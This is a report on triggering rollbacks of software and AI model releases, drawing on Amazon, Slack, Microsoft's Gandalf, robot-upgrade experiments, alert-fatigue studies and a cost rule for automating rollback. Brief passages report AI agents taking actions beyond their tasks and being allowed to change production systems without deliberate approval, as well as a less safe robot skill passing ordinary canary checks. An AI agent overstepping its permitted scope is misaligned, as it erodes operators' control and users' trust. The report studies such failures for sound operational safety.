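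If any of a team's services sets off a high-severity alarm, Amazon's system rolls back all of that team's releases in progress in the region, without first working out which one caused the fault. This is bound to reverse some harmless releases, but the team can send them out again. Unnecessary rollbacks would waste more time with large AI models, since OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. Amazon also blocks new releases while an alarm is active, though developers can override the block when the release contains the fix. It avoids starting releases at night or at weekends because an engineer may have to finish the recovery by hand after an automatic rollback.

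AWS sells a similar system to customers who run machine-learning models on SageMaker. According to AWS's *Blue/Green Deployments*, SageMaker sets up new servers beside the old ones and moves traffic across in one step or several. If any alarm goes off during a bake period, all the traffic returns to the old servers. The customer pays for both sets of servers during a staged release.

The customer has to choose the alarms and should check the samples in AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* before using them. The sample error alarm averages the old and new servers together, so AWS warns that errors on the old servers can end the release, even if the new version was meant to fix them. The alarm also counts a class of errors that Google suggests leaving out in some cases, because users can cause them by mistyping an address. Finally, it goes off only when the average error rate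 is above 1. If the rate is a fraction of requests, the alarm will never go off, so a customer should test it with deliberate errors before relying on it.

*Deploy Safety*, from the workplace messaging company Slack, reports that in 2023 the company's own changes caused 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. Customers said interruptions became more disruptive after about 10 minutes. Slack therefore aimed to detect and repair a bad release within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes manually, and to detect it before it reached 10% of servers.

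Slack spent one quarter building monitoring for its largest source of incidents and another sending alerts to people, who rolled back by hand. It then made the rollbacks automatic. By January 2025, hours of customer impact were 90% below their peak, which came in the quarter from February to April 2024. Measuring from the worst quarter exaggerates the drop, and Slack was making other improvements too. But the company already had alerts and manual rollback when impact peaked, and the steep drop came after it introduced automatic rollback in April, so the automation probably caused much of the drop.

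### How Gandalf links a fault to a rollout

Microsoft's Gandalf provides the most detailed published evidence on automatic triggers. It monitors software updates in Azure, which has more than 300 rollouts a day and where about 45% of server clusters receive more than one update in a day. Servers also fail for reasons unrelated to updates. A trigger that attributed every failure to the latest release would often be wrong, and reversing everything, as an Amazon team does, would be impractical across a whole cloud. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains how the system attributes a failure to one rollout.

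Gandalf first groups error messages that differ only in details such as a customer's ID. It then uses the past 30 days of data to forecast how often each type of fault will occur in the next hour, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

It then holds a kind of vote. A fault on a server counts as one vote against every component updated on that server beforehand. It also counts as a veto in favour of every component updated there in the 72 hours afterwards, because a fault that was already happening is probably not the update's doing. Gandalf adds these up over all servers and gives each component a score:

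**S = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]**

Pᵢ is the number of votes in time window i, and B is the number of vetoes. The four windows cover the first hour after an update, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and the whole time since the update. Their weights, wᵢ, are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most. For example, 60 votes and 2 vetoes in one window give a logarithm of about 3.0. With 60 votes and 50 vetoes, the logarithm is about −1.5, because the fault was nearly as common before the update as after it.

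Timing alone is weak evidence when many updates go out together, so Gandalf also checks location. It rules out any update that fewer than 80% of the servers with the fault had received. It then lowers the scores of older rollouts, so that new bugs with the same symptoms are not attributed to them, and identifies the remaining update with the highest score as the cause. The location check made the largest difference in tests on past rollouts, raising precision by 77%.

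In the last step, a classifier determines whether the harm is serious enough to stop the rollout, using the numbers of clusters, servers and customers affected. It was trained on past cases that the responsible teams had judged. Li and colleagues did not train a model for the blame step because the link between updates and faults keeps changing. But what counts as serious harm depends on company policy, which is much more stable.

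Gandalf runs this analysis at two speeds. The fast path uses data from one hour before and after each update and takes about 5 minutes. The slow path uses 30 days of data and takes about 3 hours, but it can find faults that appear late. In one case, servers crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to a network program, because the upgrade script had missed one version of the hardware. The slow path matters more for AI models, since most published AI regressions took days to recognise.

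When Gandalf rejects a rollout, it stops the deployment and sends the team a ticket with the evidence. It does not restore the old version, so servers that already have the update keep it until people reverse or repair it.

### What Gandalf caught, missed and wrongly blamed

Over eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on Azure's servers, with a precision of 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, but they mean only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so the figure excludes any smaller failures that Gandalf missed.

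Gandalf's recall for Azure's management services was 94.9% by the usual definition, not the 99.8% that Li and colleagues report. Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional releases and raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false. It missed 2 real problems, so it caught 37 of the 39 real problems, and its precision was also 94.9%. Li and colleagues may have counted the 2 misses as a share of all 1,200 releases instead of the 39 real problems, but on that measure a monitor that never raised an alarm would score about 97%.

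One of the misses came from incomplete logs. In the other, the faulty component reported a general timeout instead of a specific error, so Gandalf could not distinguish the fault from routine ones. Developers can reduce such problems by giving more weight to the faults that matter most. They had adjusted the weights of only 18 fault types over about six months, but removing the weights they had set for new types of fault cut recall by 73% in a test on releases from early 2019.

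Gandalf also raised a correct alarm that people overrode. During an early test stage of an update to the service that manages customers' computing resources, another component began to fail, and Gandalf issued an alert to stop the update. The team replied that, in its experience, those failures were unrelated to its service, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage. This time the team investigated more deeply and found that its update was the cause. Some customers at that stage reported problems, but by then the team had released a repair, and the fault never reached full production.

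The team's experience misled it because the fault appeared in software that another team owned. The first team's mistake did little damage because the next stage was still small and Gandalf collected new evidence there. An operator that lets people override an alarm should keep the alarm running afterwards, and should probably require a better reason for a second override.

Gandalf has also attributed a failure to the wrong update. A faulty program update deleted an important folder but caused no errors at the time. Errors appeared when a later update to the operating system of customers' virtual machines needed the folder, and Gandalf identified the operating system update as the cause. Halting that update delayed a harmless release. Reversing it automatically would have hidden the errors but left the folder missing. The blame score is best at finding the change that triggered a fault, which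 Li and colleagues acknowledge may not be the root cause.

### Rolling back a robot's skills

A new version of a robot's software, like a new version of an AI model, can complete more tasks while behaving less safely. In an April 2026 experiment described in *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared 6 sound upgrades and 8 faulty ones for each skill. Some of the faulty ones required wider permissions, moved the arm more aggressively or were harder to recover from.

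One system installed each upgrade immediately. The other checked each upgrade's compatibility and tried it in isolation. It then ran the upgrade in "shadow" mode, giving it live inputs but no control of the arm, and monitored it after installation. By the sixth round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% without these checks and zero with them. The arm completed 72.9% of its tasks without the checks and 67.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

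To test rollback, Qin and colleagues installed upgrades and then disturbed the arm with sensor noise, delayed motors, shifted object positions, or all of these together. In 240 attempts over five runs, rollback returned the arm to a safe working state 79.6% of the time. The rate was similar for every kind of disturbance. The other attempts failed even though the simulator could restore an earlier state instantly, which a real arm holding an object cannot do. They may have failed partly because going back to the old version did not remove the noise or the delay.

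The 79.6% comes from three simple skills in a simulator with artificial disturbances, and Qin and colleagues planted the faulty upgrades themselves, so it does not estimate how often a language model's rollback would succeed. A more useful finding is that an operator should check before a release that rollback will still work after it. Qin and colleagues estimate that success would have fallen to 58.3% without that check, though they calculated this from the full system's logs rather than rerunning the experiment.

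### Fixed rules, classifiers and AI agents

A fixed threshold is easy to understand, and an owner can replay it against past data and get the same result every time, but it becomes outdated as the service changes. A trained classifier such as Gandalf's can weigh several measurements together, but it needs reliably labeled past cases, and most operators of AI models have few well-documented regressions to train it on.

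An AI agent can read logs, recent code changes and reports of earlier incidents before it acts, and it can respond to a fault that nobody wrote a rule for. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent might respond to the same symptom by restarting a program in one case and adding capacity in another. This flexibility makes an agent harder to test, because it may act differently each time an old incident is replayed.

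For this reason, some developers constrain the agent with fixed rules. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large network. Critical decisions require agreement between several separate runs of a model, and every plan must pass fixed safety checks before it is carried out. The paper reports no critical incidents, and the system automatically reversed the agents' actions in a small percentage of attempts. This is encouraging, but a comparison with engineers or simpler rules handling similar incidents would be stronger evidence.

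Few such comparisons exist yet. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models to run online services. Fourteen only advised a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. The evidence for one of those two came from a user study, and for the other from test environments. No controlled comparison in production had measured whether either system sped up recovery or caused new harm.

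Commercial products have moved ahead of this evidence. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) reports that Amazon's agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, was first allowed to change customers' systems on 25 August 2026. The agent may recommend rolling back a recent change, and it lists the exact operation and how to undo that operation. But AWS states that "nothing runs until you approve".

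Microsoft's agent can change a customer's Azure systems without approval if the customer allows it. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change and then reports it. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but the plans that tell the agent how to respond to incidents are set to Autonomous by default. Meta's experience with default checks suggests that many customers will leave that setting alone, so some agents will probably be able to roll back production systems without anyone having deliberately allowed it.

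Microsoft also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automate the kinds they consistently approve. That may be long enough to judge routine restarts, but bad releases are rarer, and a customer might not see any proposed rollbacks in that time. Replaying past incidents, including ones where a rollback would have been a mistake, would test the agent on more rollback decisions.

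*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) argues that current agents cannot tell a healthy application from a degraded one, so engineers must start them by hand or connect them to a separate alarm. If so, these agents may shorten the decision lag but not the detection lag.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes limiting agents to a list of permitted actions and separating low-risk actions, which can be undone by well-tested methods, from high-risk ones such as permanent configuration changes. Rollback is not always low-risk, because its safety depends on the other components and on stored data. Knight Capital's staff, for example, made the firm's losses worse by restoring old code. For now, it seems reasonable to let an agent investigate which change to reverse but choose only from versions that people have already tested and marked as suitable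 for rollback.

### What carries over to AI behaviour

Many of these methods work unchanged for AI models. Operators can release a model in stages, keep a control group, count results separately for each version, and test a proposed trigger on old data. Ordinary crash and delay alarms are also useful, since AI services suffer outages too.

In a canary test of a chatbot, the operator should also keep each conversation on one version, and preferably each user if the model has a memory that lasts between conversations. Google points out that a canary's reply can change the same user's next request, which may then go to the control group. With a chatbot this would happen constantly, because each new request includes the model's earlier answers. A flattering answer from the new version could make the old version more flattering too, which would shrink the difference between them.

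Gandalf needs the time and location of each fault to identify the change that caused it. A crash leaves this information in a log, but flattery or poor judgement produces no error message, and the user may notice it days later or never. An operator could create a similar record by scoring a sample of answers and logging each bad one with its time, server and version. The same voting method could then search for the responsible change, including among routine operations such as load balancing, though its accuracy would be limited by the quality of the scoring.

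The signal can also improve when the new version is less safe. Qin and colleagues describe a new grasping skill that uses 40% more force and skips a safety step. It works faster and succeeds more often, so it would pass a canary test based only on speed and success rate. They found the problem by comparing how often each version came close to breaking its limits. The equivalent for a language model is to measure flattery or unsafe advice directly, alongside whatever the new version was supposed to improve.

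Even with the right signal, a decline in quality takes much longer to detect than a crash. In the earlier illustration, with 200 scored answers an hour from each version, detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% took 19 hours. If the failure rate instead jumps from 1% to 20%, the same formula requires about 37 answers from each version, which take about 11 minutes to collect. A one-hour bake period, Amazon's minimum after the one-box stage, would be more than long enough to catch the crash but far too short to catch the drop in quality.

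## Organising a human trigger: alert fatigue, judgement and authority

People are often the first to notice when an AI model's answers get worse. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service, so users, rather than monitors, often reported bad answers. Human reports were false less often than the monitors' alarms (6.6% against 11.0%), but they went to the wrong team more often and the incidents took longer to resolve. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring has probably improved since.

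People can notice a harm that nobody wrote a test for, as the expert testers did when GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. They can also take context into account. Customers' own mistakes caused 14.1% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, and rolling back would probably have done little to help with those. After a full release, the old version no longer handles any traffic for comparison, so working out whether the new version caused a week of poor results may depend on someone knowing that a new tax form came out on Monday.

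### How response changes as alarms accumulate

Hospitals have produced some of the most detailed measurements of alert fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours for their 2015 paper, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action. The table shows how long nurses outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm, grouped by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

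| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 57.6 min |

On the ward, the median response was no slower in the noisiest group than in the quietest. The difference was in the slowest quarter of responses, which took almost an hour or more. An operator who looks only at the average response time could miss this problem.

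The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A larger study in 2017, also led by Bonafide, filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours and considered several factors together. It found no effect on response time from non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses reached patients with lethal heart-rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Some of what looked like fatigue may therefore have been good judgement about which alarms mattered. However, an engineer woken by an alarm about a model's answers has much less information to judge it by than a nurse who knows the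 patient.

Repeated alerts seem to contribute more to alert fatigue than the total amount of work does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.27 million electronic reminders sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the months after their introduction. This suggests that removing duplicate alarms would help more than redesigning old ones to look new.

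A high rejection rate does not prove alert fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, but 845 of the 882 overrides concerned patients who had already taken such a drug, which may have been a good reason to continue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also warns against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention. Operators therefore need to know which rejected alarms were true.

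*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) randomly assigned volunteers to sort 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. Among the 51 people analysed, the group with more false alarms took 40% longer but caught about the same share of real attacks. Its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real attacks, was 33%, against 80% in the other group. Most of that gap arose because this group had 7 real attacks to find instead of 25. If it had judged each alarm as well as the other group did, its precision would still have been only about 40%. The task took less than an hour, so it could not show the effects of a long shift.

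Recent work on software on-call duty measures the number of alarms better than people's responses to them. *Bian Que* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that cut alarms by 75% and the non-actionable share from 80% to 15%. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports a 94.8% reduction in alarms at another company, where engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 proposed improvements to alarm rules. These reductions do not show whether engineers judged the remaining alarms more carefully.

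None of these settings closely resembles AI deployment. Nurses may hear dozens of alarms in two hours, while a rollback alarm might sound a few times a month. But the same engineer also receives alarms about crashes, storage and networks, which can use up the attention needed for a rollback alarm. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an incident takes six hours on average, including the repair and the written review. The limit is based on workload, not on evidence of when judgement fails. Google also groups related alarms so that the engineer gets roughly one page per incident. A team that regularly exceeds the limit should fix its existing alarms before adding one for rollback.

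### Ignoring true alarms and approving false ones

Alert fatigue can lead people to ignore a true alarm, but people can also act on a false one. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites earlier experiments in which people who could not check an alarm tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. The Azure team that overrode Gandalf's correct alarm trusted its own experience too much, but another team might trust the machine too much and roll back a harmless release.

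Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. This matters for rollback because AI agents now recommend what to reverse. The agent in *Bian Que* identified the root cause correctly 80% of the time, so an engineer who approved all its diagnoses would act on the wrong cause in one case out of five.

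Evidence is growing that people carelessly approve actions when AI agents ask permission. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote rules for what an agent could do. The agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. These 148 actions don't include requests that users refused, so this is not an approval rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge by, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

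Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. This is a problem for Microsoft's advice to automate the kinds of proposals that customers consistently approve, because customers who have stopped reading proposals may also approve them consistently.

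### How skill fades, and what drills can preserve

Better automation can make people worse at taking over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the rare cases where something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. But people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so an operator who mostly watches a machine gradually loses the ability to do its work. The first operators of an automated plant may still have skills from running it by hand, but later operators will never have learned them.

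Operators who only watch also lack an up-to-date picture of the system. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer woken at night has no such preparation. Having someone watch a dashboard doesn't solve the problem, because even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

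The usual reply is that drills can preserve the skill, and Bainbridge herself recommended practice on simulators. Google puts every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, runs troubleshooting exercises called "Wheel of Misfortune" and holds an annual company-wide disaster test. For AI models, a trainer could replay the data from an old regression without telling the engineer what caused it. Engineers would practise reading ambiguous evidence as well as typing the rollback command.

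Drills cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge advises teaching operators general problem-solving strategies. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. An organisation that automates its easy rollbacks should therefore expect to spend more on drills.

### When a confirmation button adds only delay

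Many operators will want a person to confirm every rollback that a machine recommends. If that person always agrees, confirmation only delays the rollback. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine makes ten recommendations a year, eight of them correct, and that each confirmation takes 25 minutes. Confirming the eight correct ones leaves users with faulty versions for an extra 3 hours and 20 minutes a year. In return, the engineer gets two chances to prevent a needless rollback.

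An operator can test for this by seeding false alarms among the real ones and counting how many the engineers reject. The security experiment used a simple form of this test. Two of its 52 alarms contained instructions about which answer to choose, and the researchers discarded the results of one person who got one wrong. Such alarms identify people who are not reading but do not test judgement. A better seeded alarm would replay a week in which users asked harder questions and both versions did worse. The drop in quality would be real, but an engineer who compared the two versions would see no reason to roll back.

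The test should also include true alarms, because otherwise an engineer who rejects every alarm would get a perfect score. The button should have no effect on the live service during a test.

A few seeded alarms are enough to identify a team that approves everything, since a team that caught half of all false alarms would miss five in a row only 3% of the time. Finer comparisons take much longer. Distinguishing a team that rejects 80% of false alarms from one that rejects 60% would take about 78 seeded alarms per team, by the formula used earlier for comparing two versions.

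Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust it. Alarms planted as tests should therefore be rare. Staff should know that they exist and learn that an alarm was a test as soon as they have answered it. If engineers still approve rollbacks for most of the false alarms, the organisation should first improve the evidence they see. If that fails, requiring their approval probably isn't worth the delay.

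### A working procedure

A human trigger works best if the operator decides as much as possible before the alarm sounds. The following procedure is one way to do this.

1. On every shift, one named engineer can roll back without a meeting or anyone's permission. A second named engineer takes over if the first does not answer.
2. Written criteria state which signals, and how large a decline, justify a rollback. The engineer may also act on reasonable suspicion when a fault does not fit them.
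3. The alarm comes with a one-page summary of the evidence.
4. If nobody records a decision within a set time, the rollback starts by default.
5. Nobody faces blame for a needless rollback that was reasonable on the evidence available.
6. The team practises the whole procedure regularly, including at night.

Written criteria will not be enough on their own. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards, so more than half of their responses were still ineffective.

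*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen explain in plain language the proposed action, the reason for it, how easily it can be undone and what will happen if the user does not respond. A rollback summary should also list every recent change, not only model releases, and compare the two versions' results, giving the number of answers behind each. It should include a few of the bad answers and state whether the earlier version is fit to restore. The machine's recommendation should come last so that it does not anchor the engineer's reading of the evidence.

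The guide says an agent should pause if the user does not respond. That is sensible when doing nothing is safe, as with an unsent email. During a regression, doing nothing leaves users with the faulty version, so the safer default is usually to roll back. Bainbridge similarly recommends automatic shutdown for industrial processes where shutting down is simple and cheap. Rollback should not be the default if no earlier version is fit to restore, or if rolling back could damage stored data. In those cases the alarm should halt the rollout and keep calling people until someone answers.

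Engineers need protection from blame for mistaken vetoes as well as needless rollbacks. If they are answerable only for their vetoes, their safest choice is to say nothing and let the time run out, and the company would be paying them to be on call without getting their judgement. Google reviews incidents by examining events rather than assigning blame, and notes that stress pushes people towards quick, habitual reactions. Reviewers of a rollback should check whether the decision was reasonable given the one-page summary, and whether the summary left out anything the engineer needed.

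### A regression at three in the morning

Suppose an alarm goes off at 3:00 a.m. because a new version is failing more tasks than the old one. The times below are illustrative, except for the five minutes, which is Google's typical limit for answering a page about a user-facing service.

| Step | Minutes | Time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| The page reaches the engineer, who acknowledges it | 5 | 3:05 |
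| The engineer wakes up properly and signs in | 8 | 3:13 |
| The engineer reads the summary | 7 | 3:20 |
| The engineer decides | 5 | 3:25 |
| The rollback runs | 20 | 3:45 |

If the first engineer does not answer by 3:05, the system pages the second, who needs the same 25 minutes and can decide by 3:30. A 30-minute limit therefore gives both engineers time to veto the rollback. If neither answers, the rollback starts at 3:30 and finishes at 3:50, only five minutes later than if the first engineer had ordered it. Without this default, the faulty version might stay in service until staff arrived at 8:00.

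Requiring a manager's approval would undo much of this. If the engineer called the manager at 3:25, the manager would need 20 minutes to answer, sign in and read the summary. A 20-minute discussion would then delay the decision until 4:05. Under the default, the rollback would already have finished by then.

Only a recorded decision should stop the timer, because an engineer may acknowledge the page and fall asleep again. An engineer in the middle of a useful check could extend the time limit once, by perhaps 15 minutes, with a written reason.

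The default will sometimes remove a good version overnight because nobody woke up to veto a false alarm. The team can restore it in the morning, and the review should record the lost hours as a drawback of the time limit. Night drills will show whether the limit is realistic. If engineers usually need 40 minutes to decide, a 30-minute limit gives them no real chance to veto, and rollback at night is in effect automatic.

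## Deciding which alarms should act without waiting for a person

With a time limit and rollback as the default, the system rolls back if nobody answers an alarm in time. The operator still has to decide which alarms should trigger a rollback immediately. Waiting prolongs the harm if the alarm is true, and acting at once causes a needless rollback if it is false, so the choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

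### A rule from expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out the general method. The designer estimates how often the person and the machine would each miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The designer then adds the prior probability of a failure and the value of right and wrong decisions, and chooses whichever has the better expected result. The version below starts from a rollback alarm that has already gone off, and it includes time because a regression does more harm the longer it lasts. It needs seven quantities:

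- p, the chance that the alarm is true
- h, the harm a true regression does per hour
- L, the hours a person takes to respond
- m, the share of true alarms that a person wrongly dismisses
- T, the hours until someone reverses a regression after a wrong dismissal
- q, the share of false alarms that a person catches
- R, the cost of a needless rollback

If the alarm is true, a machine starts the rollback at once, while a person who agrees with the alarm starts it L hours later, which adds hL of harm. A person who wrongly dismisses the alarm, which happens with probability m, leaves the regression in place for T hours, which adds hT. On average, waiting for a person adds h[(1 − m)L + mT]. Execution lag does not affect the comparison because the rollback takes equally long whoever starts it.

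If the alarm is false, the machine always causes a needless rollback, at a cost of R. A person prevents it with probability q, so waiting saves qR on average. Weighting both results by their chances, automatic action is better when:

**p·h·[(1 − m)L + mT] > (1 − p)·q·R**

The break-even value of p is therefore:

**p₀ = qR / (qR + h[(1 − m)L + mT])**

Suppose a regression does 10 units of harm an hour, a person takes 2 hours to respond, and a wrongly dismissed regression lasts 72 hours. People catch 80% of false alarms, and a needless rollback does 60 units of harm (R = 60). If people never dismiss a true alarm, waiting for them adds 20 units of harm when the alarm is true and prevents an average of 48 when it is false. Acting automatically is then better if p, the probability that the alarm is true, is above 48/68, or 0.71. If people dismiss one true alarm in ten, the average delay rises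 from 2 hours to 9 and the break-even probability falls to 0.35. If they never dismiss a true alarm but a needless rollback does only 5 units of harm (R = 5), the break-even is 0.17.

T can matter more than L. The caching bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days (360 hours). If a fault stayed in place that long after someone dismissed its alarm, and people dismissed one true alarm in ten, the break-even would be only 0.11. Alert fatigue raises m, so every noisy alarm an operator adds strengthens the case for automating the others.

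Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if that person can tell true alarms from false ones. If an engineer approves every rollback, q is zero and automatic action is better at any value of p. An engineer who dismisses every alarm catches all the false ones but also misses all the true ones, and the break-even value of p is then 0.08 with the same illustrative costs.

An AI system could check alarms instead of a person with almost no delay, but it may dismiss too many true ones. In a simulation of security alerts, Canale (2026) found in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* that a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. With those values for q and m, no delay and the same illustrative costs, the break-even is between 0.15 and 0.19, so acting at once would be better than letting such a model filter any alarm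 with a p above about 0.2. The model did better when a fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and limited what the model could dismiss. It then missed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated environments, and four in three others.

### Where the chance of a true alarm comes from

The chance p is the alarm's precision, and it depends heavily on how rare bad changes are. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them bad, and the alarm goes off for 18 of the bad ones. If it also goes off for 5% of the 980 harmless changes, it produces 49 false alarms, and p is 18/67, or about 0.27. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves about 10 false alarms and raises p to about 0.65.

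| Illustrative case | Break-even p | Who should act at p ≈ 0.27 | Who should act at p ≈ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never dismiss a true alarm, R = 60 | 0.71 | Person | Person |
| People dismiss one true alarm in ten, R = 60 | 0.35 | Person | Machine |
| People never dismiss a true alarm, R = 5 | 0.17 | Machine | Machine |

Improving the alarm moves the decision from a person to automatic action only in the middle case. Better testing before release can reverse this. If only 0.5% of changes were bad, the improved alarm's p would fall to 0.31 and the decision would return to a person, even though the alarm itself had not changed. In the top row, automatic action would be worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate fell below about 0.8%.

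An operator should measure the false-alarm rate in use, because it can differ greatly from the rate chosen during design. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop and reset a simulated robot arm when it seems about to fail. The researchers set the monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of runs and tested them on another. On the second set, a monitor that watched for a lack of progress had a rate of about 7%, and another averaged 26.5%.

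Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the false alarm rate above which each monitor would be worse than never intervening. Even for a detector that spotted every failure immediately, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% in their main trials, because a reset cost ten times as much as a typical successful run and only 11% to 14% of runs failed. In one of those trials, the progress monitor's limit was 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Standard measures of detection quality and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons based on cost showed a reliable saving over never intervening. The costs were assumptions and the robots were simulated, so the percentages do not carry over to AI models, but an operator can make the same calculation from its own logs.

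Some operators will choose to accept a low p. Gandalf's precision of 92.4% would pass every threshold in the table, but Li and colleagues found that Azure teams with few engineers preferred to receive only true alarms, while teams running critical services insisted on missing nothing. When Azure rushed out repairs for Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors, it tuned Gandalf to catch as much as possible because enough engineers were available to check every alarm. An alarm tuned that way should usually go to a person, unless the harm would happen before a person could respond.

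### Speed of harm and the size of the response

If p is 0.27, R is 60 and people never dismiss a true alarm, automatic action becomes better once harm exceeds about 65 units an hour. Some faults far exceed any such threshold. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute in 2012, so even a five-minute response to a page would have cost $50 million. But a rollback is not always the right way to stop harm quickly. Knight needed to disconnect its order router, and restoring the old code made its losses worse.

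Human response time also varies with the time of day. With the original values and no wrong dismissals, the break-even is 0.91 if someone responds in half an hour and 0.49 if nobody will respond for five hours. An alarm with a p of 0.65 should therefore wait for a person during the day but act alone on a night when nobody is on call. An operator can write this rule into the trigger.

An alarm can justify a mild response without justifying a drastic one. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the full reset with a short recovery manoeuvre, the extra penalty from acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor reliably beat doing nothing in the main trials. For an AI model, halting a rollout is milder than rolling back, because a needless halt delays a release while a needless rollback takes a good version away from people using it.

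A small canary does not by itself favour automatic rollback. At 5% of traffic, the harm per hour and the benefits lost in a needless rollback are both a twentieth of their full-traffic levels, so the break-even point stays the same. A canary does make rollback easier, because the old version is still running.

### Harms that resist a price

The rule requires an estimate of harm per hour, and nobody has a good one for flattery or bad advice. Suppose a flattering version does 5 units of harm an hour through wasted time and poor decisions, and once in 1,000 hours encourages someone to abandon essential medical treatment, which the operator counts as 50,000 units. That rare event adds an average of 50 units an hour, ten times the other harm, and the break-even is 0.30 with the original values of the other quantities. If the event happens once in 10,000 hours instead, the break-even is 0.71.

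The operator cannot learn the event's true rate by watching for it, so the choice between a person and a machine would rest on a guess. Even to be 95% confident that the event happens less than once in 1,000 hours, the operator would have to run the version for about 3,000 hours, or four months, without seeing one.

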